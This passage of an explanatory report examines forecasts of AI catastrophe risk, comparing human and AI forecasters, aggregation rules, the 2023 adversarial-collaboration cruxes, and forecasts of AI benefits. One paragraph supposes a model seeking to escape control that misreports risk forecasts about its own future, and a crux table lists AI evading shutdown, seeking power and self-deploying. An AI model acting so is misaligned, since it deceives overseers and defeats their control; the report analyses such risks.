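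Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so competes with these systems. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the people in the comparison worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. It adds that models may copy the market. When researchers showed GPT-4.5 the market prices, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. Dominus (2026) found in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had demonstrably beaten the market price they were shown. The superforecasters' median had not done so either, so the result reflects the test's limits as much as the models' shortcomings.

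Results from other contests with newer human forecasts are consistent with the institute's claim. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks models are now close to the best people on political questions, a year after writing that they could not compete. However, he works with a company that makes such systems.

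Forecasting an AI catastrophe requires skills that these contests hardly test. Many of the useful questions are conditional, such as how the risk would change if governments slowed development. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the institute tested models about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point with one thing changed, to study how well models predict the effects of a single decision. Models, like people, also forecast AI progress poorly. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI did solve one in that time.

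### AI judging AI

In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts by four leading models. According to its project page, each week every model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The dashboard shows the median of the four models' probabilities.

The models' first median forecasts for a global catastrophe caused by AI were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. LEAP's experts had given 0.3%, 2% and 5%. The models' forecasts imply a yearly risk of about 0.1% up to the end of 2030, 0.3% from then to 2050, and 0.14% for the rest of the century. Their yearly risk therefore peaks between 2030 and 2050, whereas the experts' hardly changes.

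For 2050, the lowest forecast was 1.5%, from Anthropic's Opus 5, and the highest was 7.5%, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The median of the four forecasts was 6%, so the middle two must average 6%, and neither can be below 4.5%. Opus 5 is therefore an outlier, and replacing one model could noticeably move the dashboard's figure without any news about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that each model's forecast for 2030 rose, typically by a factor of 1.42, when the model assumed unusually fast progress over the next six months.

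Agreement among the four models is not independent evidence, because two come from OpenAI, two come from Anthropic, and all four learned from much the same text. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models, without web access, the main AI Impacts question about extinction or severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among the AI researchers who had answered the same question.

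The models' narrow range probably reflects published estimates, since 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. On a question about interest rates, a model can do well by copying the market, because market prices usually reflect good information. On extinction, it can copy only published estimates, and nobody knows how good those are. If people cite the models' answers as new evidence, they count the same estimates twice.

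Simple copying explains some of Kauk's results less well. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk suggests that such models may have some information about their own abilities, but considers this unproven. A good test would be to train a model without any published estimates of AI risk and see whether it still gives 10%.

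Developers also decide how their models talk about danger, and they have a commercial interest in what the models say. A model trying to escape human control would have a reason to understate the risk. Scores on ordinary questions don't reveal either problem, because a model could forecast elections honestly for years and misreport only the forecasts that affect its own future. For now, the reasons models give for their forecasts are probably more useful than the forecasts themselves, because people can check the reasons.

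### Whether policy should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to researchers or companies forecasting AI extinction, but they want governments to disregard the results. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. One is to use a reference class, but they think no past events are similar enough to AI extinction. Another is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory, which exists for asteroid impacts but not for AI. Astronomers can estimate how often large impacts should occur from thousands of small ones, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would ruin harvests worldwide.

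Narayanan and Kapoor describe the remaining method, personal judgement, as "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times smaller. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a democratic government must be able to justify its restrictions to the people they burden. On this view, somebody's guess is not a good enough reason to stop a company from releasing its models openly, for example.

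They also expect selection to push the guesses too high, and add that in some circles a high estimate signals commitment. Reciprocal scoring could further distort forecasts in future tournaments, since forecasters now know the 2022 medians and can score well by staying near them.

In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Shendruk (2026) calls an estimate of extinction risk "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that averaging many hunches produces only another hunch. She thinks the numbers seem authoritative because of who states them, and that they distract from harms AI already causes, such as scams and sexual blackmail. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also says there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

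Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, agrees that the forecasts are rough and should not be treated as highly reliable. But she argues that governments cannot avoid guessing. A government that lets companies rush ahead is betting that the harm will be small, and one that regulates them is betting that the harm it prevents will outweigh the benefits it gives up. Governments make these bets even when they don't state a probability. She adds that the survey has already corrected the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction.

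Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman of Metaculus asks how much restrictions would increase the risk, and points out that words such as "negligible" mean very different things to different readers.

Another advantage of numbers is that they let readers check a forecast for consistency even when events can't test it. One of Hickman's examples shows this by accident. She imagines someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that blacks out the United States for a day, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if that attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because the blackout scenario alone contributes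 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the stated total. Nobody could have found the mistake if this person had said only "extremely unlikely" and "more worried".

The critics are right that a single estimate of extinction risk can't justify a costly law, and the forecasting record supports them more strongly now than when they wrote. They also advised anyone who does use these estimates to prefer the superforecasters', citing research in which domain experts did worse than trained forecasters. The record supports this advice less well, because the two groups tied on the tournament's resolved questions and the experts were less wrong about AI.

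Whether it matters which group is right depends on the decision. Participants in the tournament also said how they would divide an extra $10,000 between existential risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave the largest share to AI, despite their eightfold disagreement about extinction, so someone with a small research budget would not need to know which group was right. A government considering a halt to AI development would need to know, because a halt would give up so much that extinction risks of 0.38% and 3% could lead to opposite decisions. Neither group's track record shows which figure is closer to the truth.

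## Combining estimates and finding the causes of disagreement

When forecasters disagree and no track record shows who is right, an assessor who needs one figure has to combine their estimates. The rule for combining them can matter as much as the estimates. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts worried about AI gave a 20% chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and sceptics gave 0.12%. A plain average is about 10%, but another reasonable rule, the geometric mean of the odds, gives 1.7%. A government that would pay for a precaution only if the risk exceeded 5% would pay under the first rule but not the second.

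### Rules for combining probabilities

The plain average, or arithmetic mean, suits an assessor who thinks one camp is right but has no idea which. If each has a 50% chance of being right, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.12% = 10.06%. Almost all of this comes from the higher estimate, so the result would still be about 10% if the sceptics had said one in a million.

The other rule works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. It takes the geometric mean of the two camps' odds:

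combined odds = √(*o*₁ × *o*₂), where *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*)

The geometric mean of the two odds, 0.25 and 0.0012, is 0.0173, or a probability of 1.7%. Using it assumes that the estimates are noisy readings of the same evidence, each as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. If both camps learn something that triples their odds, the combined odds also triple. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, this holds only if the assessor also gives more weight to the camp that found the new evidence less surprising.

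The geometric rule is very sensitive to tiny numbers. The lowest forecast at the start of the 2023 study was 0.0000001%, and combining that with 20% gives 0.0016%. A single forecast of zero makes the combined estimate zero. A typing error that put three extra zeros after the decimal point in one of two small estimates would cut the result about thirtyfold, and one participant in the study did have to correct a typo.

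The arithmetic mean seems the better starting point for these two camps, because they disagree about how the world works and one of them is probably much nearer the truth. But giving the camps equal weight is also a choice, and an assessor who thought the sceptics nine times as likely to be right would get 2.1%.

A median resists extreme answers, but it can hide a large minority. If 60 experts say 1% and 40 say 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is 20.6%. The median would stay at 1% even if all 40 raised their estimates to 99%. A median can also be a value that hardly anyone gave. At the end of the 2023 study, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest among the worried experts was 2.4%, so the median of all 22 participants was 2.2%. With 12 sceptics and ten worried experts instead of 11 of each, the median would have fallen within the sceptics' range.

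In cases like this it is more honest to report both clusters, or a range. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that ignorance is the main source of uncertainty about AI risk, and that a single probability does not express ignorance well. Its example is a die with a star on one side and three sides that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. The lower figure is called the belief and the upper one the plausibility. A range is enough if the same decision is best at both ends. Otherwise, the assessor has to find out why the two figures differ.

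### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a 2023 study in which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used adversarial collaboration, where opponents work together to try to find out why they disagree. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and other specialists, many of them recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

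The question was whether AI would cause human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" by 2100. A collapse meant a population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Losing control to AI would not count if people survived in large numbers. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected to this emphasis, saying they shared most of the worried camp's views but thought extinction was about five times less likely than other extremely bad outcomes.

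For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants argued on a forum and met in pairs every two weeks, usually with a moderator, to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
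| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small change owed little to the discussion. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because of how politicians and the public responded to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar outcome for the 2022 tournament. Scholars in other fields seem somewhat more flexible. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants in adversarial collaborations said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

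Misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the deadlock. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked each camp to list the other's best arguments, the lists closely matched what the other camp had written itself. The dispute also wasn't mainly about whether a few people would survive somewhere remote, because the camps were still far apart on whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The worried camp put the chance at 32% and the sceptics at 1%.

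### Which cruxes would narrow the gap

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They turned 33 into questions that each person answered in about ten minutes, and four into questions that took about an hour. All but one would be settled by 2030. For each event *C*, participants gave its probability and their probability of catastrophe *U* if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then worked out the probability of catastrophe if it did not happen from

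*P*(*U*) = *P*(*C*) × *P*(*U*, given *C*) + (1 − *P*(*C*)) × *P*(*U*, given not *C*)

There are 121 ways to pair a sceptic with a worried participant. The last column of the table shows how much the median pair's disagreement should change, on average, once the answer is known.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, worried camp | Chance, sceptics | Expected change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator such as METR finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | −5.4% |
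| A robot assembles a complicated model car from written instructions | 20% | 5% | −2.8% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | −2.1% |
| A developer tries to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | −2.0% |
| AI writes better AI-writing software and deploys it without permission | 10% | 2% | −1.6% |
| The computing power needed for a leading result falls a hundredfold within a month | 15% | 2% | −1.4% |
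| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | −0.6% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | −0.1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | +2.0% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | +10.3% |

The percentages can't be added up, because the events are related and nobody gave forecasts for combinations of them.

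The best crux, whether an evaluator finds the dangerous abilities, can widen a disagreement as well as narrow it. Two participants with the aliases Blake, a sceptic, and Yael started at 0.2% and 22.9%. If an evaluator finds the abilities, Blake moves to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, which widens the gap. If no evaluator does, Blake stays near 0.2% and Yael falls to 19.4%. The gap narrows on average only because the second result is more likely, and by the study's measure the reduction is about 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

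This figure depends on how the forecasters' probabilities are combined. Using Yael's own probability, the evaluation should leave Yael's forecast unchanged on average, since a consistent forecaster can't expect to move in a known direction. Yael gave the finding a 31.5% chance and Blake gave it 15%. Rosenberg and colleagues used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives a probability of 22%, and the expected narrowing comes entirely from replacing Yael's probability with this lower one. The crux therefore tests whether dangerous abilities will arrive as soon as the worried camp expects. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 fits part of the question's description, but the question also requires an evaluator to conclude that AI could spread and survive attempts to switch it off.

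Cruxes that widened the gap show whom each camp trusts. The median worried participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6% if the alignment researchers became less worried, while the median sceptic's would not change. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether other superforecasters would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people read such a change as a sign of new evidence. That is sensible, but it also means that each camp could wait for the other's experts to change their minds and learn nothing when they do.

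Progress in AI would do little on its own to resolve the disagreement. Sceptics put the risk at 0.12% if AI solved new mathematical problems and 0.10% if it did not, while the worried camp thought the risk would be slightly lower if it did. Participants also considered one development beyond 2030, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The worried camp's median forecast was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and the two camps' answers did not overlap. Participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean for the risk. Ten thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it and four saw no effect. Some would take the growth as proof that people could control powerful AI, and others as proof that powerful AI had arrived.

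These conditional forecasts are fragile, and people may not know what would change their minds. When worried participants spent ten minutes on a question about two AI disasters with growing death tolls, their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe if this happened was 37%. When they spent an hour on it, the median was 17%, lower than the estimate they started with. Many had also said that new policies would hardly affect their estimates, but some lowered them within weeks because politicians were paying attention.

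### After 2100

The two camps disagreed much less about the long run. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or average life satisfaction falling below four out of ten.

| Period | Worried participants | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

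Over the thousand years, the worried camp put the risk at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The sceptics' estimates for the three periods add up to almost 40%, but medians of separate answers need not sum to the median of the total. Both camps thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100. But the worried camp expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. Sceptics argued that the last few tasks would be hard to automate, that robots would lag behind software, and that people might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

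The camps still disagree widely about extinction. The wider set includes misery and partial population loss, but on extinction by 2100 they remained hundreds of times apart. The median worried participant gave a 12% chance that AI would cause it intentionally, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%. For extinction through human misuse of AI, the figures were 0.5% and 0.03%. Forecasts for the year 3023 deserve even less trust than those for 2100. Still, many sceptics evidently think the danger is real but distant. Someone who wants to persuade them should argue more about speed, and about whether AI would have a reason to kill everyone, than about whether powerful AI is possible.

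*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on the AI debate on the Lex Fridman podcast, usefully sorts each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. In the 2023 study, the definition of catastrophe explains some of the gap between sceptics and the worried camp, and facts that will be known by 2030 explain very little. Most of the remaining disagreement is causal. Sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the worried camp started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived.

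The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that rational people with the same prior beliefs cannot disagree if their current probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. The 2023 participants learned each other's probabilities and still disagreed, so either their priors differed or at least some of them did not treat the others' judgement as evidence, and more discussion of the same kind would not resolve either problem.

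### Does knowledge raise concern?

A simpler explanation for the disagreement is that sceptics haven't read the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited. The survey asked how familiar they were with safety concepts and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI. Despite the paper's title, it did not ask for probabilities. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, though it is central to the argument that AI would seek power.

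The experts' answers fell into two loose clusters. Some saw future AI as a tool that people can switch off, and others saw it as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research, but the correlations are weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. It correlated at just 0.09 with the view that AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Of all respondents, 77% held that view, so most of them did not need to know the technical terms to take the subject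 seriously.

A correlation also can't show whether the reading or the worry came first. Safety researchers, who made up 9% of the sample, know the terms because of their jobs, which they probably took because they were worried. Field also gave respondents one of four short texts at random, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article. None had a significant effect. This is only slight evidence against the idea that knowledge raises concern, because the texts took just a few minutes to read and only 87 people got that far in the survey.

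More intensive exposure to the arguments did change some people's estimates. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk by Soares and a discussion at Harvard. Of the 15 who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates of the risk and none lowered them. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Before the event, people who had read more about AI risk were no more worried than the others, which neither explanation would lead us to expect. But this audience had chosen to attend a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its median estimate was already around 50%. The increase may also reflect the speaker's skill or a wish to agree with him.

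The 2023 study provides the best evidence against ignorance as the explanation for scepticism. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and their estimates stayed near 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues had picked them because they were sceptical, so they may be unusually hard to persuade. Together, the results suggest that a first encounter with the argument can raise concern, but that familiarity explains little of the disagreement among people who already know it. A proper test would randomly assign AI researchers to a long course covering both sides and question them again a year later.

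### Finding the unknown that matters

An assessor only has to settle the disagreements that could change a decision. Sensitivity analysis, which changes one number in a model at a time, shows which numbers affect the result most. But a number can greatly change the estimated risk without changing what anyone should do.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company can release an AI model now or delay it for a year. The delay would cost $30 billion and remove the danger. A disaster would cost $1,000 billion and would happen only if the model has dangerous goals and the monitoring fails to catch it. The best estimates of these probabilities are 10% and 20%, so releasing the model now has an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.2 × $1,000 billion = $20 billion. That is less than the cost of the delay, so the company should release the model now.

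| Unknown | Possible values | Expected loss from release | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model has dangerous goals | 6% or 14%, equally likely | $12 billion or $28 billion | Release either way |
| Monitoring fails | 10% (four chances in five) or 60% (one in five) | $10 billion or $60 billion | Release if 10%, delay if 60% |

Research that settled the first unknown would be worth nothing for this decision, even though one value is more than twice the other. The second unknown is the one to investigate. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after learning something instead of before. There is one chance in five that the company would discover the monitoring is bad, delay, and save $60 billion − $30 billion. The information is therefore worth

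0.2 × $30 billion = $6 billion

and the company should pay up to that much for a perfect test. Real tests make mistakes. One that caught 80% of bad monitoring systems and wrongly failed 10% of good ones would be worth $3.2 billion.

Varying one number at a time can miss unknowns that matter only in combination, so the analyst should also vary several at once. Here the first unknown still makes no difference, because once the company knows how good the monitoring is, the same choice is best at 6% and at 14%.

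Rosenberg and colleagues also use the term "value of information", but they measure how much an answer would change someone's beliefs, not their decisions. An answer can change beliefs without changing decisions. If Blake and Yael would each support a costly precaution only above a 5% risk, the study's best crux would change neither of their decisions, since Yael stays above 19% and Blake below 1% whatever the evaluator finds. With the same threshold, an accepted solution to alignment would reverse the median worried participant's decision by lowering their estimate from 25% to 2%, although both camps gave such a solution only a 5% chance by 2030.

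Timing also matters, because an answer that arrives in 2030 cannot help a company decide on a release in 2027. Developers can start now on one of the unknowns listed earlier, which is whether tests predict behaviour in use.

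## Estimating the benefits

In the invented release decision, a year's delay cost the company $30 billion. That figure stands for whatever people lose by waiting, such as delayed medicines and income they never earn, so in a real decision somebody would have to estimate it. Like an estimate of harm, the result would depend on what the forecaster counts, the date they choose, their assumptions and the baseline they compare against.

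Many assessments list benefits without estimating how large they would be. The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, for example, identifies ten priority benefits, including faster science and higher productivity, alongside ten priority risks. Such a list is useful for checking whether an assessment has left anything out.

### What to count

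The simplest measure is the number of lives saved, but it treats a death at five and a death at 85 as equal. Health researchers therefore also count the years lost to early death or poor health. *Burden of disease scenarios by state in the USA, 2022–50* forecasts disability-adjusted life-years, which add years lost to early death to years lived in poor health, with the latter weighted by severity. If a woman who would have reached 80 dies at 60, after ten years with an illness weighted 0.3, the loss is 20 + 10 × 0.3 = 23 years.

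Economists can put a dollar value on added years of life. In *The Economic Value of Eliminating Cancer*, Philipson, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate that ending cancer deaths in the United States for 35 years from 2030 would prevent 30.7 million deaths and save 380 million years of life. They put the benefit at $197 trillion, using the values that the federal government applies when it assesses regulations. That is about 12 years of life per death prevented and $520,000 per year of life. Most of this benefit would not appear in GDP, because people don't buy the extra years.

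GDP also misses much of the value of cheap or free services. One way to measure this value is to ask people how much they would need to be paid to give up a service for a month. Experts on the LEAP panel expected the average answer among American chatbot users to be about $450 in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if AI progress is rapid. A few heavy users with very high answers dominate these averages, so the typical user probably gains much less.

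Knowledge has no agreed unit. Pollsters usually measure well-being by asking people to place their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10, where 10 is the best life they can imagine. Measures of different benefits overlap (healthier people earn more, for instance), so adding them together would count some benefits twice.

### Slow and rapid progress

In LEAP's tenth wave, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, experts forecast benefits under the same slow and rapid scenarios as in its questions about catastrophe. The table gives the median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

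| Outcome | Recent figure | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years (2023) | 85 years | 95 years |

The experts expect annual deaths to fall from 2.5 million to 1.65 million if AI progress is slow, and to 500,000 if it is rapid. The gain from faster progress is therefore 1.15 million lives a year, not two million. This figure doesn't measure the effect of AI as a whole, because the slow scenario also includes capable AI assistants.

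The forecast covers only the year 2050, and the total number of lives saved by then depends on when the gap opens. If the gap widens steadily from zero in 2030, rapid progress saves about 11.5 million lives by 2050. If the gap starts to widen only in 2040, the total is half that.

The experts forecast a surprisingly modest life expectancy of 95 in 2100 for a world where AI can match or surpass the best human researchers by 2030. American life expectancy rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023, and the same gain over the next 77 years would bring it to 92. Past gains may be hard to repeat, because some of them came from preventing child deaths, which are now rare. Even so, the experts must either expect strong obstacles or have relied heavily on the historical trend.

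These forecasts are medians, so they largely leave out the risk of catastrophe. LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100, assuming rapid progress. A forecaster can believe this and still give a median of 95 years, so anyone who needs an expected value has to add the catastrophic outcomes to the calculation.

### Why life satisfaction stays flat

The world's average score on the ladder was 5.44 in 2025. LEAP's median forecasts mostly rise to 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, whether AI progress is slow or rapid, and none exceeds 6.1. Forecasters pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had barely moved the score. Some expected AI to enrich only a few people or to cause a "crisis in human purpose".

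Personal relationships are another possible reason. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports an earlier survey wave in which 68.4% of experts expected AI to make Americans worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. Yet 57.5% expected its overall effect on the country to be positive.

The ladder score may also be a poor measure, since it barely changed during a pandemic. If technology improves the best life people can imagine, they may give the same answer while living much better. The ladder does show large differences between places, though. Americans averaged 6.72 in the most recent figures, well above the world average.

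A flat average also leaves out how long people live. Someone who lives to 95 at a steady 5.5 has ten more years of life than someone who lives to 85 at the same level. "Health and wealth without happiness" therefore fairly summarizes the forecasts for an average year, but not for a whole life.

### Growth, and who receives it

Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for two decades. If AI progress is rapid, LEAP's median expert expects 5% growth in 2050, a rate that would double an economy in 14 years instead of 35. For emerging and developing economies, the forecast is close to 6%, compared with 4.4% in 2025. Some forecasters argued that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, and that poor countries would lose their traditional route to development, in which workers move into more productive jobs.

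A longer survey gives lower figures for the United States. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, reports forecasts collected between October 2025 and February 2026 from economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted completed it. The table shows the median forecasts for a world of rapid AI progress.

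| Group | Growth per year, 2025–2029 | Growth per year, 2045–2049 | Adults in the labour force, 2050 | Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.5% | 55% | 80% |
| AI experts | 3.7% | 5.3% | 54% | 80% |
| Superforecasters | 3.7% | 4.0% | 54.6% | 75% |
| General public | 3.5% | 4.5% | 57.7% | 80% |

About 62% of American adults are in the labour force now, and the richest tenth held 71.2% of wealth in 2023. A fall in participation could be a benefit or a harm, depending on whether people stop working because they can afford to or because nobody will hire them.

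The economists' forecasts also suggest that the typical household would receive a fairly small part of the gain. Assuming rapid progress raises their forecast of GDP in 2050 by 25%, but it raises their forecast of median household income by only 7%, from $93,175 to $100,000.

Without any assumption about AI, the economists expected growth of 2.5% a year, although on average they gave a 61% chance to at least moderate AI progress by 2030. Karger and colleagues wanted to know whether economists disagree about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI will do to the economy. They used the rule that

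total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenario averages

and then divided each part into what individual economists were unsure about and what they disagreed about. For growth from 2025 to 2029, the shares were as follows.

| Source of the variance | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to growth at a given level of AI | 78.7% | 16.1% |
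| Which level of AI arrives | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI's effects was therefore more than fifty times as large as disagreement about its arrival, and both were small compared with the uncertainty each economist acknowledged. The result contradicts Cunningham's 2025 argument that the dispute is about the AI rather than the economics.

This finding depends on how little the economists expect AI to do. If rapid progress has probability *p* and changes growth by *d* percentage points, the variance between scenarios is

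*p*(1 − *p*)*d*²

The economists gave rapid progress an average probability of 14% and expected it to add roughly one point. Uncertainty about whether it happens therefore contributes 0.12 to the total variance of 2.2, or about 5%. If they had expected it to add ten points, the contribution would be 12, far more than all other sources combined. Cunningham may therefore be right about people who expect AI to transform the economy, while Karger and colleagues are right about economists who don't.

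They also say that respondents who imagined the same scenario may have pictured different abilities, which would show up as disagreement about effects. They add that the survey's prominent display of historical data may have pulled the forecasts towards the past.

### Bottlenecks

The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably. Shortages of energy, chips and data centres could also limit how widely people use AI, while ageing populations and trade wars could offset some of the gains.

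Many of LEAP's forecasters doubted that treatments discovered by AI would do much in the near term to reduce deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria. They blamed the remaining deaths on poverty and inadequate health systems. This seems right, because doctors can already cure most tuberculosis and malaria and control HIV. The forecasting question therefore mainly tests whether AI would help deliver medicine, and a question about Alzheimer's disease would have tested discovery better. Several forecasters thought AI could reduce these deaths by reducing poverty, but this is less likely to work if most of the extra economic growth goes to rich countries.

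The distribution of benefits also matters within rich countries. Many forecasters expected the gains in American life expectancy to depend on income, while optimists thought AI would tackle the main causes of death in ways that most people could afford.

Clinical trials for new drugs take about a decade on average, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn’t That Far Away* (2026). If a drug takes 13 years to develop, including ten in trials, an AI system that found the molecule instantly would shorten the process by less than a quarter.

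AI could help more by choosing drugs that work. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reproduces rough figures from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA): about 70% of drugs pass the first phase of trials, 33% the second and 25–30% the third. Multiplying these gives a success rate of about 6%. Doubling the second-phase pass rate would double the number of successful drugs, even if no trial ran faster. There is little sign yet that AI is improving this rate. *Big Pharma Bets Big on AI* reports that 70% of candidates fail in the second phase, and that the failures include AI-designed drugs from BenevolentAI and Recursion Pharmaceuticals.

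### Faster research is not yet better lives

Research has sped up more than the forecasters expected. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

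These results are strong evidence that AI can do research beyond what any person has managed, and they give us reason to put more weight on the rapid scenario, but they are much weaker evidence about welfare. Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they don't yet know why. Alpöge called his attempt at a readable version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages, an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). A proof that nobody understands adds less to human knowledge than one that people can learn from and apply elsewhere.

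The delay is clearer in medicine. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) dosed the first patient in what it calls the world's first phase III trial of a drug designed with generative AI. Phase III trials take one to four years. As of October, no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval, and the closest candidate, zasocitinib, was due for a decision in early 2027. Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered is disputed, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

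A computer can check a proof in a day, but a medicine has to work in people and then reach them. To judge whether faster research is improving lives, assessors should therefore track how many AI-designed drugs pass phase 2 trials, how long approval takes, and how many patients receive the drugs.

### Beyond human level

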